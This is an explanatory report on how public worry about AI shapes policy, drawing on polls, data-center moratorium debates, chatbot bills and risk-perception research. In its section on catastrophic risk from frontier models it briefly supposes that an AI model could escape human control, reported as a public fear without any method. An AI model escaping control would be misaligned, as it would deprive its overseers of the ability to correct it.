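# Public Concern About AI and the Risk of Ineffective or Misguided Policy

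## How public concern becomes policy, and how a policy can miss

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) now leads governments to act, but the resulting measures do not always reduce the harms people fear. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a federal moratorium (a temporary ban) on building AI data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. He cited rising electricity bills, lost jobs and the dangers of advanced AI. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge shares many of those worries, but argued in *Pausing isn't policy*, in the magazine Asterisk, that companies would build where rules were more favorable and that AI would keep advancing.

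### From a worry to a result

An event or experience makes people concerned about an issue, and the issue gains salience, which is the weight people give it in their attention and votes, as distinct from their opinion about it. Voters or campaigners then demand a particular measure. A legislator puts it into a bill, the bill becomes law, an agency or court enforces the law, and companies or users change what they do. If any of these steps fails, the harm can continue unchanged.

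Political scientists disagree about how often public opinion influences policy. Most studies start from questions that pollsters happened to ask, but Barabas (2016), in *Democracy's Denominator*, started from hundreds of issues on the US national agenda between 1947 and 2000 and found opinion mostly unrelated to policy outcomes. Many other researchers find that policy does follow opinion, especially on issues people care about. One famous result, that US policy hardly reflects what low- and middle-income citizens want, may come from a choice of method. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, showed that researchers had kept only the questions on which income groups disagreed, and that the pattern in this subset misled them about the full set. AI has become a salient issue, so the findings that policy follows opinion probably fit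 it better, but a government can move in the direction the public wants and still pass an ineffective law.

An event can lead people to blame the wrong cause. Thierer (2013) pointed out in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* that after a shocking crime, people may blame the violent video games the culprit played, even if the games had nothing to do with it. Concern also may not affect votes, since someone may tell a pollster that AI is worrying and then vote on the price of food. When voters do give an issue priority, some harms get more attention than others. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) observed in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* that politicians respond with proposals against whichever harm looks most prominent.

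An event sometimes opens a policy window, a short period in which a new law becomes possible, and legislators in a hurry reuse text they already have. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made this complaint about chatbot bills in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). It accepted that recent child suicides and violent shootings establish a clear need for effective rules, but argued that many of the nearly 100 state bills introduced simply copied age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans from social media laws.

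Officials also have to understand what the public is asking for. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared public consultations on AI in three countries. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, and academics sent more than half of the Colombian ones. None of the three governments advertised its consultation widely, and officials did not appear responsive to the few people who wrote in.

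*In a democracy, the people are supposed to get what they want*, a contribution to a 2026 forum in the *Journal of Public Policy*, describes what officials need in order to act on a public demand they have heard. Their incentives to act must outweigh competing ones, and they must have a way past limits of budget, information and law. The competing incentives are large for AI policy. According to Entrepreneur's *Americans are furiously rebelling against AI*, AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the 2026 midterm elections to fight the backlash.

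A law may lack inspectors, penalties or a workable definition of what it covers. Even a well-enforced law can change little besides paperwork. In *On Policy Responsiveness*, Wlezien distinguishes what governments decide and carry out from the outcomes people experience. Outcomes follow policy closely where government controls most of what happens, as with access to abortion, and less closely where it does not, as with the economy. AI looks more like the economy, since companies and their users make most of the important choices.

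### Ineffective, misguided and counterproductive measures

An ineffective measure does little to reduce the harm it targets. For example, state legislators worried about teenagers who discuss suicide with chatbots might require a warning in small print that no teenager reads.

A misguided measure targets the wrong cause of a harm, or a harm much smaller than people think. For example, a town's electricity bills might double because the utility is replacing storm-damaged lines. If the council responded by banning a data center that isn't yet connected to the grid, bills would keep rising.

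A counterproductive measure increases the harm it was meant to reduce, or makes a better measure harder to adopt. To protect patient records, a hospital might ban its doctors from using an approved AI note-taker. If the doctors then paste those records into free chatbots on their own phones, the ban has made the records less secure. A legislature does slower damage when it passes a weak law and then turns away campaigners for a stronger one, saying it has already acted.

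All three verdicts depend on the goal, so anyone judging a policy has to name its goal first. A halt that keeps a noisy data center out of a valley has served the people who live there, even if the developer builds it two counties away. If the goal was to slow AI, the same halt has achieved nothing. The Sanders bill has several goals, since its moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws on pre-release government review of AI products, job losses, electricity rates, community vetoes over data centers, subsidies and union labor. Critics and supporters can therefore disagree about whether the bill is useful because they are judging it by different goals.

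A bill that is unlikely to pass may serve another purpose. Purser, in Asterisk, treated the Sanders proposal as a messaging bill, whose effects come from the debate it starts, and could not tell whether those effects would help. The bill might make AI safety look like a left-wing cause, or it might push Republicans to think harder about governing AI. A symbolic policy, one that mainly shows that government has done something, can therefore have effects, though perhaps not on the harm named in its title.

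Once the goal is clear, four questions do most of the work:

1. Was public pressure a cause of the measure? A law that follows an outcry may have been years in drafting, or may suit a company that wanted it anyway.
2. Does the measure act on the cause of the harm? This takes some account of how the harm comes about, which campaigners and legislators often skip.
3. Is it binding, and does anyone enforce it? A company can drop a voluntary pledge when the pledge becomes expensive. A statute without an enforcer may be little better.
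4. What does it displace or prevent? Displacement is the movement of a restricted activity to another place, firm or method. A measure can also prevent useful products, or use up the time and goodwill that a better law would have needed.

### Which measures can reach which harms

"AI" can mean a chatbot, a building or a possible catastrophe, and a measure against one of these may not touch the others.

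Some harms come from AI products in use, such as when a chatbot encourages a child's self-harm or a hiring tool rejects people unfairly. The company that offers the product can usually change it, so measures that act on the company have the best chance of working. Georgetown Law's list of options for chatbots includes a ban on offering them to children and a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. ITIF prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and tools for parents. The two differ on how far to go, but all of these measures apply to the product.

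AI infrastructure causes different harms. Critics of data centers complain of higher electricity bills, heavy water use and noise from cooling systems, as Axios reported in *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). Local and state governments can already address these harms with tools such as zoning, building permits and rules for who pays for new power lines. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wants Congress to ensure that state and local governments keep control of permitting decisions. But a zoning board can't control what a chatbot tells a child, and if it blocks a data center, the company can run the same chatbot from one in another state.

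The third group is catastrophic risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People worry, for example, that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or that one could escape human control. A single model could do the damage from anywhere, so a measure has to bind the few developers able to build one, and eventually developers in other countries too. In Asterisk, Purser proposed a government safety institute with the power to require evaluations of frontier models, along with controls on chip exports and protection for whistleblowers.

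Limits on data centers affect catastrophic risk only indirectly. They restrict construction to limit compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models), and limit compute to slow advances in AI capabilities. Some researchers would instead cap compute itself or track the chips. These measures target the cause of the risk more directly but need international cooperation. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues complained that people who want governments to take over advanced AI do not explain how they would persuade China to give up its own supercomputers. The same objection applies to compute caps. It casts doubt on whether countries would agree to a cap, but does not address whether one would work if they did.

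### Who counts as an expert

Experts who criticize the same measure may have different objections, and some may think it can work under certain conditions, so a report should specify who made each criticism and what it was. On data center moratoriums, the libertarian Cato Institute called the approach a "misguided policy sledgehammer" and warned of lost innovation and unsolved underlying problems. Purser objected that a moratorium would not make AI safe. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a moratorium can work if officials use the time to gather data, improve transparency and bring residents, legislators and companies together.

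Governments struggling to understand AI lean on academics and business leaders who developed it or invested in it, and Aaronson and Moreno noted that such people often have a direct interest in whether and how the state regulates. Critics of regulation have stakes too. Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, told a reporter that he had suggested a moratorium on state AI laws in a 2024 paper, according to R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, including Thierer, argued that company heads who warn of extinction are also advertising how powerful their products are, and that the funder Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into building up the field that studies such risks.

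People with a stake in the outcome can still be right, but their stake is a reason to look at the evidence behind their argument. It is also a reason to give some extra weight to those who concede a point against their own side, as ITIF did on the need for chatbot rules.

Expertise cannot answer every policy question. A hydrologist can estimate how much water a data center will draw from a river, but whether the valley should trade that water for tax revenue depends on what its residents value, and the hydrologist has no special standing to decide that. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) argued in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* that rules which ignore what people think and feel risk losing legitimacy and effectiveness. But public support, however broad, cannot make a halt on construction slow AI down if developers move elsewhere.

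### The charge of technopanic

Thierer made the best-known case against letting public concern steer technology policy. In 2013, while at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, he defined technopanics as "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies, especially when young people use them. The idea comes from sociologist Stanley Cohen's 1970s work on moral panics.

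Thierer argued that a technopanic rests on a simple argument that an activity will lead to something frightening and so must not be allowed. His example was violent video games, and he found four gaps in the case against them. The evidence that games cause violence is disputed, other things in a child's life may explain the violence, children react differently, and even if some games harm some children, parents and schools have remedies short of a ban. He argued that advocates and officials cover such gaps with threat inflation, stirring up more alarm than a disinterested analysis would justify. The results include early, sweeping regulation and attention diverted from more serious risks. Thierer preferred education, experiment and gradual adaptation.

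The 2024 paper applied this to AI. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues described a press that profits from fear (a *Guardian* editor reported five times as many readers for worst-case AI scenarios as for best-case ones) and warned that some of the worst American laws, including the internment of Japanese Americans, were made when fear was at its peak. They also conceded that algorithmic systems can pose real threats, that many critics make levelheaded arguments, and that public pressure on politicians is not bad in itself, though people who borrow the label tend to leave these points out.

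The label "moral panic" has since been applied to disputes over land and power lines. The Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026) calls opposition to data centers "a new moral panic" and a repeat of the 1970s campaign against the Seabrook nuclear plant.

Critics reply that industry uses terms like "moral panic" to avoid answering complaints. The Reward Foundation called the term "emotional blackmail" in its introduction to an essay by the technology expert John Carr defending moral panics, and named tobacco, technology and pornography companies among those that use it. Benton Institute's *The Return of the Techno-Moral Panic*, about social media platforms, argues more mildly that some panics are plain reactionary traditionalism but more are concrete complaints, and that helplessness drives them more than fear does.

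In 2026 the dispute moved from panic to foreign influence and extremism. Pro-AI groups told Axios that accounts linked to China were stoking opposition to data centers, but admitted that they could not say how many of the posts came from China. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA answered that corporations always blame "outside agitators" when they want to dodge criticism. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026) criticized US intelligence documents that warn of anti-tech violence against data centers, which it saw as an easy way to silence critics. Some foreign activity is real. The risk firm Alethea counted about 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media in the first half of the year. But *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms* (Roth, 2026) pointed out that Alethea had studied only data centers and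 offered no evidence that foreign states had started or amplified criticism of AI systems themselves.

Thierer's four gaps are a fair test of any alarm, but an industry can avoid applying the test by calling the alarm a "panic." One of the posts that the pro-AI groups flagged to Axios came from an account based in Africa and described homes in Georgia that lost water pressure after Meta built a data center nearby. The post drew on stories like one in the *New York Times*. The account's location doesn't affect whether the homes lost water pressure or whether the data center was the cause.

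## What people fear about AI and what they want done

Polls can measure how worried people are about AI, how high a priority it is for them, or which policies they support, and a high figure for one does not imply a high figure for the others. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

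### How worried people are

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a poll that the Associated Press and the research center NORC published in October 2026, 64% of adults said so, 27% called the pace about right and 8% called it too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure for February, 63%, although Pew also let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Those people seem to be ones who would otherwise have called the pace about right or too slow, since only 19% and 2% gave Pew those answers.

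Survey results vary more when the questions about AI are broader. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five national surveys by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. More Americans were negative than positive in all five, but the size of the gap depended heavily on whether people could choose a middle answer.

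| Poll (2026) | Adults | Negative | Positive | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 22–28 | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned | 37% equally both |
| Annenberg, June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | 42% expect a negative impact on the US | 17% expect a positive one | 32% equally both |
| Quinnipiac, March 19–23 | 1,397 | 55% expect more harm than good | 34% expect more good than harm | none |
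| Ipsos, October 9–13 | 2,545 | 57% call AI bad for society | 42% call it good | none |

In Gallup's May survey of 3,270 adults, which also offered a middle answer, 9% answered positively. Much of the apparent enthusiasm in the Quinnipiac and Ipsos polls may therefore come from people with mixed feelings who had no middle answer to choose.

Roser left out polls that use opt-in online panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

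The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Most of the rise among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years. Concern has kept rising among adults under 30, and 55% of them are now more concerned than excited. Some of the change might come from wording, since Roser notes that the 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition.

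Members of both parties worry about AI, but Democrats worry more. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The gap was wider on the AP-NORC question about pace, with about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans saying "too fast." People also worry more about AI's effect on society than on themselves. In the October Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57% called AI bad for society and 49% called it bad for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

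Opinion of AI is more favorable in much of the world than in the United States. *Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries and reports excitement and nervousness separately, so the same person can count toward both. In the Asia-Pacific region, 64% were excited and 39% nervous, compared with 39% and 56% in Europe and 47% and 50% in North America. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) notes that the two feelings are about equally common worldwide and often occur in the same people. People under 35 had the highest levels of both, at 56% excited and 52% nervous, according to Computer Weekly's *61% dos brasileiros não confiam totalmente nas ferramentas de IA* (2026). *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) summarizes a Gallup survey of 37 countries that found more optimism than concern overall but high levels of worry in Western countries. A politician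 who assumes that the rest of the world shares American opinion will overestimate how many other publics want AI slowed.

### What people are afraid of

The share of Americans who fear human extinction from AI can be 17% or 73%, depending on the question. When Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could truthfully answer "somewhat concerned." The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, according to 최 in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선*.

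Questions about the size of the risk get lower numbers. In the October Ipsos poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico between September 13 and 15, and 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These results could all be accurate. The 73% supports the claim that the public takes extinction seriously, but it does not show that most people think extinction is likely.

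People worry more about other people using AI than about AI acting alone. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, though most respondents worried about both.

When pollsters offer a list of possible harms, more people worry about familiar ones than about extinction. In the October Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. Pew found in June that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern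 was losing jobs to AI, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 all day and night.

The order changes again when people answer in their own words. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) asked the 57% of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high for their main reason. The most common answer, from 27% of them, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think critically. Another 18% mentioned the difficulty of telling what is true, and 17% doubted that people could control AI. The most common fear is hard to address by law, so it may influence legislation less than fears about a particular company or building.

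The reasons people give for opposing data centers depend just as much on the polling method. In May 2026 Gallup asked why people opposed having one built locally. Water and energy each accounted for 18% of answers, and fear or distrust of AI for 4%. In March, Quinnipiac let opponents give more than one reason, and 72% cited electricity costs and 64% water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came first at 28%, followed by quality of life at 15%, distrust of AI and the industry at 13%, and utility costs at 10%.

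These reasons call for different remedies, since rules on water and power lines would not satisfy someone who wants AI itself stopped. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said data centers represent voters' fear of losing their livelihoods to AI. Gallup's 4% counts against that reading, though people may not give every reason they have. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that, in the network's exit polls, voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one.

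### How much AI weighs in votes

When Gallup asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, fewer than 0.5% at one point named AI. In NBC's exit poll of November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress.

AI has become more salient, but the difference between those numbers doesn't measure the increase. Gallup's question is open-ended, so respondents have to think of AI without a prompt and name it over inflation, immigration and every other issue. NBC named the issue and asked how much it mattered, and voters could call five other issues major factors as well. NBC also combined AI with data centers, so its figure would include someone who voted over an electricity bill. Gallup interviews adults in general, while NBC's exit poll covered people who had just voted, after a campaign full of advertisements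 and speeches about data centers. To measure the increase, a pollster would have to ask the same question at two different times.

A larger sample would not show what a voter means by "major factor." The firm SSRS polled tens of thousands of midterm voters for the Associated Press and other outlets, with a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026). That margin accounts only for chance in who ends up in the sample.

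Concern looks more modest when polls ask people to rank issues. CBS News found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. In a pre-election Marquette poll, Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centers but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The time frame also affects the rankings. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reported that when Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about the next five years, just over a third put AI development among their top concerns, ahead of immigration and energy security.

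Questions about hypothetical candidates probably exaggerate how much AI matters to voters the most. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that about seven in ten respondents to Quinnipiac's September poll said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails on AI. But real candidates also have a party and positions on other issues, such as taxes. Most Republicans in the CBS exit polls opposed a data center in their area, and they still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

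The issue may still have moved some voters. The researchers in Talking Points Memo found that opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. The cause could run either way, since people who had already decided to vote for a Democrat may have adopted that candidate's view of data centers. Politicians acted as if the issue mattered. Nazzaro and Frazin reported that a growing number of Republicans abruptly turned against data centers as the backlash grew. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas was among them, but he still lost his race.

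### Which measures people support

Support for regulating AI is broad. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% opposed this. In the Annenberg survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said "too little." Even among people who expected AI's impact to be very positive, 43% said the same, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

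Many of these people doubt that government can do what they want. Annenberg found that 52% want the federal government, rather than the states, to take the lead. But Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters in a January poll lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. About four in ten adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI. A legislator could conclude from these polls that voters want strong rules, or that they expect so little that they will not notice weak ones.

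Polls that ask about one goal at a time also don't show legislators which goals people would give up when goals conflict. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% thought it important to stay competitive with China. When Quinnipiac made people choose between safety and innovation, 81% put safety first.

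*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment on how people want AI to be regulated. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw pairs of made-up regulatory proposals that varied at random in three respects: whether the aim was innovation or safety, whether government or technology companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. People picked the proposal they preferred and rated both. They did this for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading a balanced account of the benefits and risks in each area. The random variation allowed Lundgren and Tallberg to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would pick a proposal.

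Safety mattered most. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation (roughly 56% against 44%). They also preferred government to company control and international to national rules, but each of these preferences was about a quarter as large. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, weaker in India, and small enough in China that it could be due to chance.

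The other two preferences varied more by country. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US favored government control, Brazilians leaned slightly toward self-regulation by companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK favored international rules, while the Chinese preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. This is a problem for anyone hoping that public pressure will produce a treaty, since most such plans need both China and the US.

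Lundgren and Tallberg concluded that the US approach, which emphasizes innovation and the market, fits public preferences worst, even among Americans. Their data support this on safety and government control. But respondents rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale, so a government that chose one might face less anger than the word "misaligned" suggests. The study used quota samples matched to each country's population by age, gender and education, not random samples. It also tested broad principles, and a majority for "safety" does not show whether legislators should license models, audit them or ban them.

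### Where AI researchers agree with the public

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, expected researchers' opinions to differ greatly from the public's. They invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take a survey in June and July 2024, analyzed 4,260 responses, and compared them with 2023 surveys of the British public.

The public and the researchers mostly agreed about harms. From a list of ways AI could make people's lives worse, both groups had the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. Next, the public chose worse customer service and the researchers chose reduced social interaction. Both groups also appear to want more regulation, according to an earlier Pew study cited by O'Donovan and colleagues that included 1,013 AI experts.

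Researchers and the British public disagreed about the benefits of AI. Among researchers, 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers, but 36% of the public, saw no way for AI to improve people's lives. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, though those based in the UK did not differ much from the rest. The findings give a government little support for blaming public worry on ignorance of the technology, because the people who build it worry about similar things.

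O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Only 3% named existential risk, such as human extinction. The team saw this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and in policy.

The survey is weaker evidence of how likely researchers think extinction is. It asks for only one worry, so someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe and a certainty of misinformation might reasonably write "misinformation." The team counted worries about aligning and controlling AI separately, at 4%, and some of those people may have had catastrophe in mind. The response rate was under 8%, and the answers date from summer 2024. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI were all calling for AI development to be paced, as The Blaze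 reported, and researchers' main worries may also have changed.

### How easily stated support changes

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research organization Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Its follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, surveyed a new sample, in which 31% disagreed, and asked respondents to explain their answers.

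The most common objection, from 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more, especially climate change. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Another 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Many of these people were rejecting the comparison with other problems or the timing. They might still support rules to make AI safer, so it would be wrong to count them as opponents of AI safety. Some agreement may have been shallow. Rethink Priorities did not formally analyze the comments of people who agreed, but noted that many simply repeated that AI was a risk.

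Another poll that year found agreement 11 points higher with a nearly identical statement. YouGov surveyed 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, and 70% agreed, according to Portfolio's *Kiderült, mennyire rettegnek az emberek a mesterséges inteligenciától* (2023). The difference may come from the sample, the answer options or the questions that came before, and a few points in a poll are weak support for an argument.

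Larger differences appeared in September 2026, when Senator Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Supporters of the bill could cite Politico's poll, which offered a choice between pausing AI development to reduce the risks and continuing it. Forty-eight percent chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Opponents could cite a poll by CBS News and YouGov, which began interviewing the day after Politico's poll closed and found that most Americans preferred to slow AI down and very few wanted it stopped completely.

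Quinnipiac's poll later that month helps explain the difference. It offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. When a poll offers only pausing and continuing, some people who want AI slowed probably choose the pause. A permanent ban also sounds harsher than a halt with a condition for ending it. The safest conclusion from all three polls is that Americans want AI to develop more slowly, though there is no clear majority for stopping it.

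Support can also fall sharply when people are told what a measure or project would cost them. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites another Politico poll, in which 37% of people supported a new data center in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the center would add $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12% if it would add $50. Even the initial result is unusual, since Quinnipiac found 65% opposed to a local AI data center in March and 72% in September. About a third of Politico's respondents neither supported nor opposed the project, and a town council that assumed they consented could face opposition once their bills rose.

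## Why attention settles on some risks and remedies

Americans have many worries about AI, but only a few become demands on legislators, such as a halt to data centers or a human operator in every driverless taxi. Research on older hazards suggests how this happens. Some risks frighten people more than others that kill as many. The fear spreads from person to person, and telling people the harm is unlikely does little to calm them. Then someone presents a proposal they have had ready for years as the solution.

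### Dread and unfamiliarity

In a 1978 study, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to rate 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. They rated each on nine characteristics, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and whether it kills many at once. The ratings fell mostly along two dimensions, dread and unknown risk. Dread risks are catastrophic, probably fatal and frightening at a gut level. Unknown risks are new, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. In *Perception of risk* (1987), an overview of this research, Slovic presented it as a way to anticipate public reactions and wrote that well-intended policies might fail without that understanding.

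*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online. Those who judged risk gave 10 to the item they thought least likely to kill and scored the others against it. Nuclear power averaged 64, motor vehicles 50 and X-rays 20, although cars kill far more people than nuclear power does. The order of the hazards had barely changed since the 1970s, but dread had more influence. Most radiation experts also disagree with the public about sources of radiation, rating nuclear waste as less risky and medical X-rays and radon gas as more risky, according to *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012).

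AI seems likely to provoke this kind of fear. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes it as typically very novel and hard for people to control, and traffic hazards as familiar. But when Americans told Pew their worries about AI in their own words, they most often said that it erodes human abilities and connections. The theory fits that worry less well than it fits fear of extinction.

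The theory also explains less than its fame suggests. Most studies average participants' ratings before looking for patterns, which hides disagreement and makes the patterns look stronger (Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2007, *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*). *Factors in Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 2000) estimated that the model explains only about 20% of the variation in the raw data. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokolowska and Rey, 2025), which tested 382 people on a list that included newer hazards, the two dimensions appeared clearly in the averages but only modestly in individual answers. Dread and unfamiliarity therefore predict which hazards a country will fear better than they predict which of its citizens will fear them.

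Sokolowska and Rey found a much stronger link between perceived risks and benefits. The more benefit people saw in an activity, the less risk they saw in it. This link may matter more for AI than dread does, given that over a third of the British public saw no way for AI to improve their lives.

### How a fear spreads

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, argued that this shortcut can turn a local worry into a national one. An event gets people talking about a danger. People who know little about it assume that those talking have good reason to worry, while people with doubts keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. As a result, everyone hears more examples of the danger and fewer reasons for calm. Kuran and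 Sunstein called this process an availability cascade and the people who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs," a group in which they included companies and officials as well as activists.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example was Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old canal that a chemical company had filled with more than 21,000 tons of waste. In 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, read frightening newspaper stories about the site and began going door to door. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had reported that the toxicity was not threatening, but residents distrusted the official figures. In 1980 someone leaked a study that found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, before the EPA could have other scientists review it. Reviewers later rejected the study, but by then President Carter had ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Congress passed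 the Superfund law that year to clean up waste sites, and had allocated $13.6 billion by 1994. Kuran and Sunstein argued that nobody had proved a significant risk to anyone at Love Canal, and that the money could have saved many more lives if the government had used it to address diet, exercise or smoking.

Later health studies make the example less clear-cut. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) followed 6,181 residents and found no difference in overall death rates, but *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) found higher rates of some cancers than in comparison populations. *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (Currie, Greenstone and Moretti, 2011) compared births within 2 kilometers of a Superfund site with births 2 to 5 kilometers away, before and after cleanup, across five large states.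 Living close to a site before cleanup was associated with a 20 to 25% higher risk of congenital anomalies. The cascade relied on bad studies, but it may still have led to a law that protected some children.

Kuran and Sunstein's second case shows how far off an early risk estimate can be. In 1989 an environmental group estimated that Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The television program *60 Minutes* publicized the claim, and apple growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000. Some scientists still defended the original alarm.

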